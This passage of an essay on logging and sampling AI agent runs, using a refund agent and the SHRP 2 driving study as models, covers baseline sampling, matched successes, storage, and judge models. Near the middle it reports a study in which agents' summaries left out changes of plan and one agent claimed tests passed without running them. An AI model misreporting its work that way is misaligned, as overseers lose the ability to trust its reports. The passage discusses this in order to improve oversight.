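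A team working with agents can also run the experiment that the army refused. It could write four versions of the refund agent's instructions, using lessons from successes only, failures only, both, or neither. The first three versions would draw on the same number of records, and the team would test all four on new tickets in a simulated shop. It would need about 1,440 independent runs per version, or roughly 5,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 84%. At $0.02 to $0.15 per run, the model calls would cost about $120 to $870. Writing the lessons and checking the results would probably cost more, and the team would have to repeat the experiment with several sets of lessons to be sure that the result didn't come from one unusually good or bad set.

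## How to record AI work so that success can be studied

A team would need good records of the refund agent's successes before it could learn from them. Road-safety researchers faced the same problem with driving, since nearly every trip ends well and leaves nothing to investigate. They recorded everything, searched the recordings for crashes, and also studied a random sample of uneventful driving.

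### How a driving study recorded ordinary trips

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) monitored about 3,400 American drivers between 2010 and 2013. Each car had sensors for speed and braking, and four cameras that filmed the driver's face and hands and the road ahead and behind (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016, *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*). The equipment recorded nearly all of every trip, producing 5.5 million files from consenting drivers. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *Overview* reports a total of more than a million hours of video.

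Researchers searched these files with about a dozen "triggers", rules that flag signs of trouble such as very hard braking. Staff then watched the video to confirm what had happened. They identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, and expect that they missed others.

So far this resembles a tail sampler that looks for errors, but the researchers also picked 32,586 short segments of driving at random as a baseline. In the main set of 20,000, each driver's share of the segments is proportional to the time they spent driving faster than 5 mph. Every driver contributed at least one segment, whether or not they crashed.

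The baseline serves the same purpose as the successful runs in the e-mail search example. Hankey and colleagues point out that drivers check their mirrors constantly, so someone who watched only the crashes might blame them on mirror checks.

Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, used the baseline to estimate risks from 905 crashes. Their method compares two ratios:

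odds ratio = (crashes with the activity / crashes with no distraction) ÷ (baseline segments with the activity / baseline segments with no distraction)

Drivers talked on a hand-held phone in 3.2% of baseline segments. The odds ratio for doing so was 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.1), which suggests that talking roughly doubles the odds of a crash. Calculating this ratio required data from the baseline segments as well as the crashes.

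A baseline doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, repeated the analysis and found that many of the drivers on the phone were also doing something else, such as adjusting a device, while the comparison group was doing nothing else. Some records also involved driving errors such as speeding. When Young, a driving-safety consultant, corrected for both, the estimate fell below 1. The second correction is debatable, because talking on the phone might cause some of the errors. But Young could test the result only because the database uses the same fields to record distractions and errors in crashes and in ordinary driving.

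The baseline also showed that drivers interacting with a child in the back seat had a lower crash risk than alert, attentive and sober drivers in general, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Perhaps people drive more carefully with children in the car. An investigator who studied only crashes could not have noticed the lower risk.

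### A random sample of agent runs

Suppose the company that makes the refund agent now runs it 100,000 times a day for 500 shops, and 1% of runs fail. It could copy the driving study by choosing a small number of runs at random when they start and keeping their full records, whether or not they fail. This baseline sample would show what ordinary work looks like and how common each practice is.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If the agent follows some practice in 1% of runs, the chance that a random run lacks it is 0.99, and the chance that *n* random runs all lack it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the practice at least once, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05:

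n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so n = 299

| Share of runs with the practice | Random runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are the same whether the service handles 100,000 runs a day or ten million. If reviewers read 299 random runs and never see a practice, they can also be fairly confident that it occurs in less than 1% of runs.

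However, one example is not much to learn from, and the company would need about 915 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least five. The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise the practice. If they miss it half the time, they need 598 runs for a 95% chance of noticing one example.

Marking 12 in every 100,000 runs would yield about 360 a month, almost always enough to supply the 299. Small shops would rarely appear among them, so the company could follow the driving study and add at least one run from each shop, then adjust the counts to correct the totals.

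### Successes that match each failure

A random sample is inefficient for explaining a particular failure, because most of the runs in it involve different requests. The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, handled a similar problem in studying crashes by matching each crash with up to four six-second clips of the same person driving uneventfully during the previous three months. It chose clips in which the speed, type of road, traffic and surroundings were close to those before the crash.

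Matching can change the result a good deal. *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, reports that drivers manipulating a phone had about five times the odds of crashing, with no adjustment for the driver or the conditions. AAA Foundation's *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, which used matching, reports 1.83 times the odds for tasks that involve looking at and handling a phone. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

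For each failure that its staff review, the company could pick four successful runs with the same kind of request, agent version and difficulty at the start. Suppose a lookup finds nothing, an e-mail search finds two orders, and the agent refunds the wrong one. The four matches would be successful runs that also had an empty lookup and a customer with two orders. If the agent compared the product names in all four but chose the most recent order in the failed run, the reviewer has a specific difference to investigate. Four matches prove little, but comparing 50 failures with 200 matches could show whether the difference is typical.

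The company should match only on conditions that existed before the agent made the choice under study. If it matched on whether the agent searched e-mail while studying whether e-mail searches are risky, the searches would be equally common in both groups by design.

Matched runs also can't replace the random sample. Hankey and colleagues considered both designs and chose random segments, mainly because these could answer more questions. A matched sample can't show how common a practice is, since the failures determine which successes it contains.

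### Recording conditions and adjustments

Staff in the driving study filled in 75 fields for each crash or near-crash but only 37 for each baseline segment. Many of the fields omitted from baseline segments, such as the driver's evasive manoeuvre, apply only to a crash or near-crash. But an agent can make adjustments in any run, so the company should record the same fields for successes and failures.

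| Field | The kettle run | What an analyst could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model, instructions and tools | The versions in use that day | Whether the work changed when the agent did |
| Missing or conflicting information | No match for the order number; two dates that led to different decisions | Which difficulties successful runs overcome |
| Retries | None | Whether successes depend on an unreliable service |
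| Changed plans | One, from the order number to the e-mail address | How often the usual route works |
| Checks before acting | The return policy and the delivery date | Which checks prevent mistakes |
| Questions to the customer | None | When asking leads to a better result |
| Human corrections | None | How much of the success is due to staff |

A program can fill in most of these fields from the tool calls. It can count a second call to the same tool with the same arguments as a retry, and any lookup before the payment as a possible check. A change of plan is harder to detect. The simplest rule is to count any switch to another tool after a call is refused or returns nothing. This would catch the e-mail search but miss changes that the agent made for other reasons.

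A log of an agent's actions records much that the agent's own summary leaves out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared each agent's final message with the log of its actions in 5,851 public coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven. A model's reconstructions of the types of action in a session, based on the message alone, scored an average of 0.20 out of 1.

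Much of this omission is due to brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. A message that listed everything would be useless to a busy developer. But the messages left out nearly as much in good sessions as in bad ones. After adjusting for session length, they omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

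How the messages reported changes of plan matters more for Safety-II. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions implied by each message with the agent's original plan and with its actual work. When the agent had followed its plan, the message was usually closer to the work than to the plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the message resembled the original plan. The measure is coarse, because four claims can't imply much of an order, and the study covers only coding. But if the pattern holds for other agents, summaries tend to leave out the adjustments that someone studying everyday work most wants to see.

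Some claims also had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed although it had only searched the test files, not run them. The company should therefore use the tool calls to fill in the field for checks, and use the agent's text only as a clue to its reasons.

### Checking later that the success lasted

When a refund run ends, nobody knows yet whether it succeeded. The payment may fail to reach the card, staff may reverse it, or the customer may write again. A program could check for these events after 30 days and label the run "held", "reversed" or "unknown".

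Later reversals could change which practices look good. Suppose 99.5% of runs in which the agent doesn't check the delivery date appear successful when they end, compared with 99% of runs in which it does. After 30 days, staff have reversed enough decisions to reduce the figures to 97% and 98.8%. An analyst with only the first figures would recommend skipping the check.

Even after 30 days without a complaint, the company can't assume the problem was solved, because a customer who wrongly lost $42 may decide that complaining isn't worth the effort. The company could ask the customers in its baseline sample whether their problem was solved. Some won't answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so the company should keep "unknown" as a separate label and not count it as success.

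### Storage and reading time

The company can keep a run's structure for longer than its content. The structure includes the sequence and timing of the steps and the fields in the table above, without names, addresses or messages. The content is all the text from the customer, the tools and the model. Mint divides traces in a similar way, but this design also keeps the full text of a random sample.

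A study of 29 customer-service runs from an online-shop benchmark gives an average record of 35,870 characters, or about 36 kilobytes. If the structure takes 2 kilobytes, the company would need this much space before compression:

| Record | Which runs | How long | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | All | 1 year | 73 GB |
| Content | All | 45 days | 162 GB |
| Content | About 610 a month: the baseline sample, 50 failures and their 200 matches | 1 year | 0.3 GB |

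The total would fit on a laptop. The 45-day limit leaves two weeks after the 30-day check to match newly discovered failures with successes. A company with stricter privacy rules could delete most content within days and keep only the last row. It would then have to choose matching successes before deletion, and would have none for failures discovered later.

Other agents would need far more space. At the 56 megabytes per run that Yu and colleagues reported for one company, 100,000 runs a day would produce 5.6 terabytes. Keeping all the content for 45 days would take about 250 terabytes, but a month's 610 selected runs would take 34 gigabytes.

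Reading is the larger cost for the refund service. In the driving study's staff tests, coders needed 3.5 to 4 hours for 20 baseline segments or for 7 crashes and near-crashes. That is about 11 minutes per baseline segment and 32 minutes per crash. An agent run may take more or less time than a few seconds of video, but at the same pace a month's work would be:

| Runs to read | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
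| Baseline sample | 299 | 56 |
| Failures, chosen at random | 50 | 27 |
| Successes that match them | 200 | 37.5 |
| Total | 549 | about 120 |

In the driving study, experienced coders were limited to six hours a day because the work requires so much concentration. At six hours a day, one person could read the 549 runs in 20 working days. Reading every failure would take about 16,000 hours a month, and reading every run would take about 19,000 hours a day.

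The company would also have to check how reliably its reviewers rate the records. The driving study's coders gave the expert answer about 92% of the time for baseline segments, but only 68% of the time for traffic density, which they rated on a seven-level scale. Merging neighbouring levels made the ratings much more consistent. Reviewers would probably have the same trouble rating an agent's recovery on a seven-level scale, so a three-level scale of "recovered", "partly recovered" and "did not recover" would be better.

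### Keeping more of the rare routes

A random sample of 299 runs would probably miss a practice that occurs in one run in a thousand. Adaptive tail sampling could help find it. Honeycomb's *Bringing the Most Advanced Sampling to the OpenTelemetry Collector* explains that the sampler groups traces by a "fingerprint", a combination of attributes that the team chooses. It uses the logarithm of each group's volume to decide how much to keep, so it keeps a larger fraction of the traces in small groups.

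Suppose the company's fingerprint distinguishes three routes, and it wants to keep 1,000 of 100,000 successful runs. If the sampler divided the places strictly by logarithm and gave any that a small group couldn't fill to the others, the result would be:

| Route | Runs | Kept by a random 1% sample | Kept by the adaptive sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number found | 90,000 | 900 | about 498 |
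| Search by e-mail address | 9,900 | 99 | about 402 |
| Double charge found and both payments refunded | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Adjusted counts would still give correct totals. The sampler also suits agents better than the fixed wait described earlier. By default it decides two seconds after the root span arrives, which happens when the run ends. The company would have to raise the 30-second limit on waiting for the root span, because longer runs would otherwise reach it before they finished.

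Including the full sequence of steps in the fingerprint would put nearly every long run in its own group, as with Mint's patterns. OpenTelemetry's *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor* warns that a growing number of groups can make the sampler less accurate and increase its memory use. The company could instead build the fingerprint from a few of the fields above, such as whether the agent changed its plan and whether it checked anything before paying.

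The adaptive sampler would make a good practice harder to find if the fingerprint doesn't capture it. If the practice occurred only in runs where the order number worked, the sampler would keep 0.55% of those runs instead of 1%. The company should therefore keep its random baseline sample too. OpenTelemetry still labels the adaptive sampler "alpha". Honeycomb's example configuration keeps every error and about 10% of everything else, so the team has to decide to use the sampler for studying successes.

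### What to ask a judge model

Reviewers can read only a few hundred runs a month, but a language model could read them all. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a system called LiteTrajEval that needs only one model call per run:

1. Before any scoring, a model studies the outputs of past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors.
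2. For each new run, a program applies these rules to every step. A step that matches no rule gets the status "ok".
3. The program shortens the record to 50,000 characters if necessary. It shortens "ok" steps first, then warnings, then errors.
4. A judge model reads the result, scores the run, and lists the steps where it may have failed and the likely causes.

Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 73 failed runs, including the 29 customer-service runs used for the storage estimate. Scoring all 73 cost about 11 cents with the cheapest judge. At that price, the company could score 100,000 runs a day for about $150. GPT-5-mini would cost about $570 a day and take 24 seconds per run, so the company would need to score about 30 runs at a time to keep up.

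LiteTrajEval can score every run of an agent that investigates faults in a cloud service at Huawei, where the researchers work. That agent completes only hundreds of runs a day, so a service with 100,000 runs a day would be a much larger test.

The system could read every successful run and still reveal little about how the agent succeeded. In the kettle run, the shipping lookup worked, so its status would be "ok". If the record were too long, the program would shorten that step before any step with an error. The judge would look for failures, find none, and return an empty list. The company would pay to read about 99,000 successful runs a day and learn little more about them than it would from a log set to WARN.

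LiteTrajEval could also report faults that don't exist. Every run in the test had failed, so a judge that reported a failure in every run would have had a perfect detection rate. Phan and colleagues don't report how often LiteTrajEval finds faults in successful runs, so the company would need to find out before using its scores to compare successes.

Their scoring guide isn't limited to faults, since it covers checking evidence and recovering from problems. They also report that other projects reuse the system with different questions. The company could add these two:

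1. Did the agent meet a difficulty that its usual route would not have solved, such as missing or conflicting information? If so, give the step where it appeared, what the agent did about it, and the tool result that shows this worked. If not, answer "none".
2. What did the agent check before its first action that it could not undo? For each check, give the step and explain what the agent should have done if the result had been different. If it made no relevant check, answer "none".

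For the kettle run, a good answer to the first question would cite the empty order lookup and the e-mail search that found the kettle. A good answer to the second would cite the delivery date, because a delivery more than 30 days earlier would have meant refusing the refund. Both questions allow the answer "none", as questions to Anthropic's summarising tool should, and for the same reason.

The judge should answer both questions for failures too. If it finds a relevant check in 80% of successes and 75% of failures, checking may do little to explain why some tasks succeed and others fail. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the company has a good reason to study checking more closely, though the failures may also have involved harder requests.

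The judge's answers will need to be compared with people's. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported an agent's claims, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. With a judge that lenient, the company would count many checks the agent never made. The company could have reviewers answer the same two questions for the 299 baseline runs before they see the judge's answers, then measure how often their answers match the judge's.

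### What people would have to explain

In the driving study, the cameras usually showed very little of what other drivers were doing, and the sensors could miss a near-crash in which only the other car swerved. Each car therefore had a button that started a 30-second audio recording, so the driver could describe what had happened. The company could give support staff a similar button to explain why they had corrected a refund, or why an unusual one was a good idea.

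Staff also affect the agent's success in ways its records don't show. They may keep difficult tickets away from it, or phone a customer before it replies. If they handle the hardest 5% of requests themselves, the records will make the work look easier and the agent more reliable than either would be without them. Someone who sat with the support team for a day could see this happen and ask how staff decide which tickets to keep.

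Records of human supervision can also be misleading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb, without a full review. A log records a developer's approval the same way whether she read the whole change or only its first line. An interviewer could ask what she looks at, when she reads more carefully, and what led her to trust the agent with some tasks and not others.

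Customers know things that the staff and the agent don't. The kettle customer asked for a refund, but she might have preferred a new lid if the agent had offered one, and the company would have to ask her to find out.
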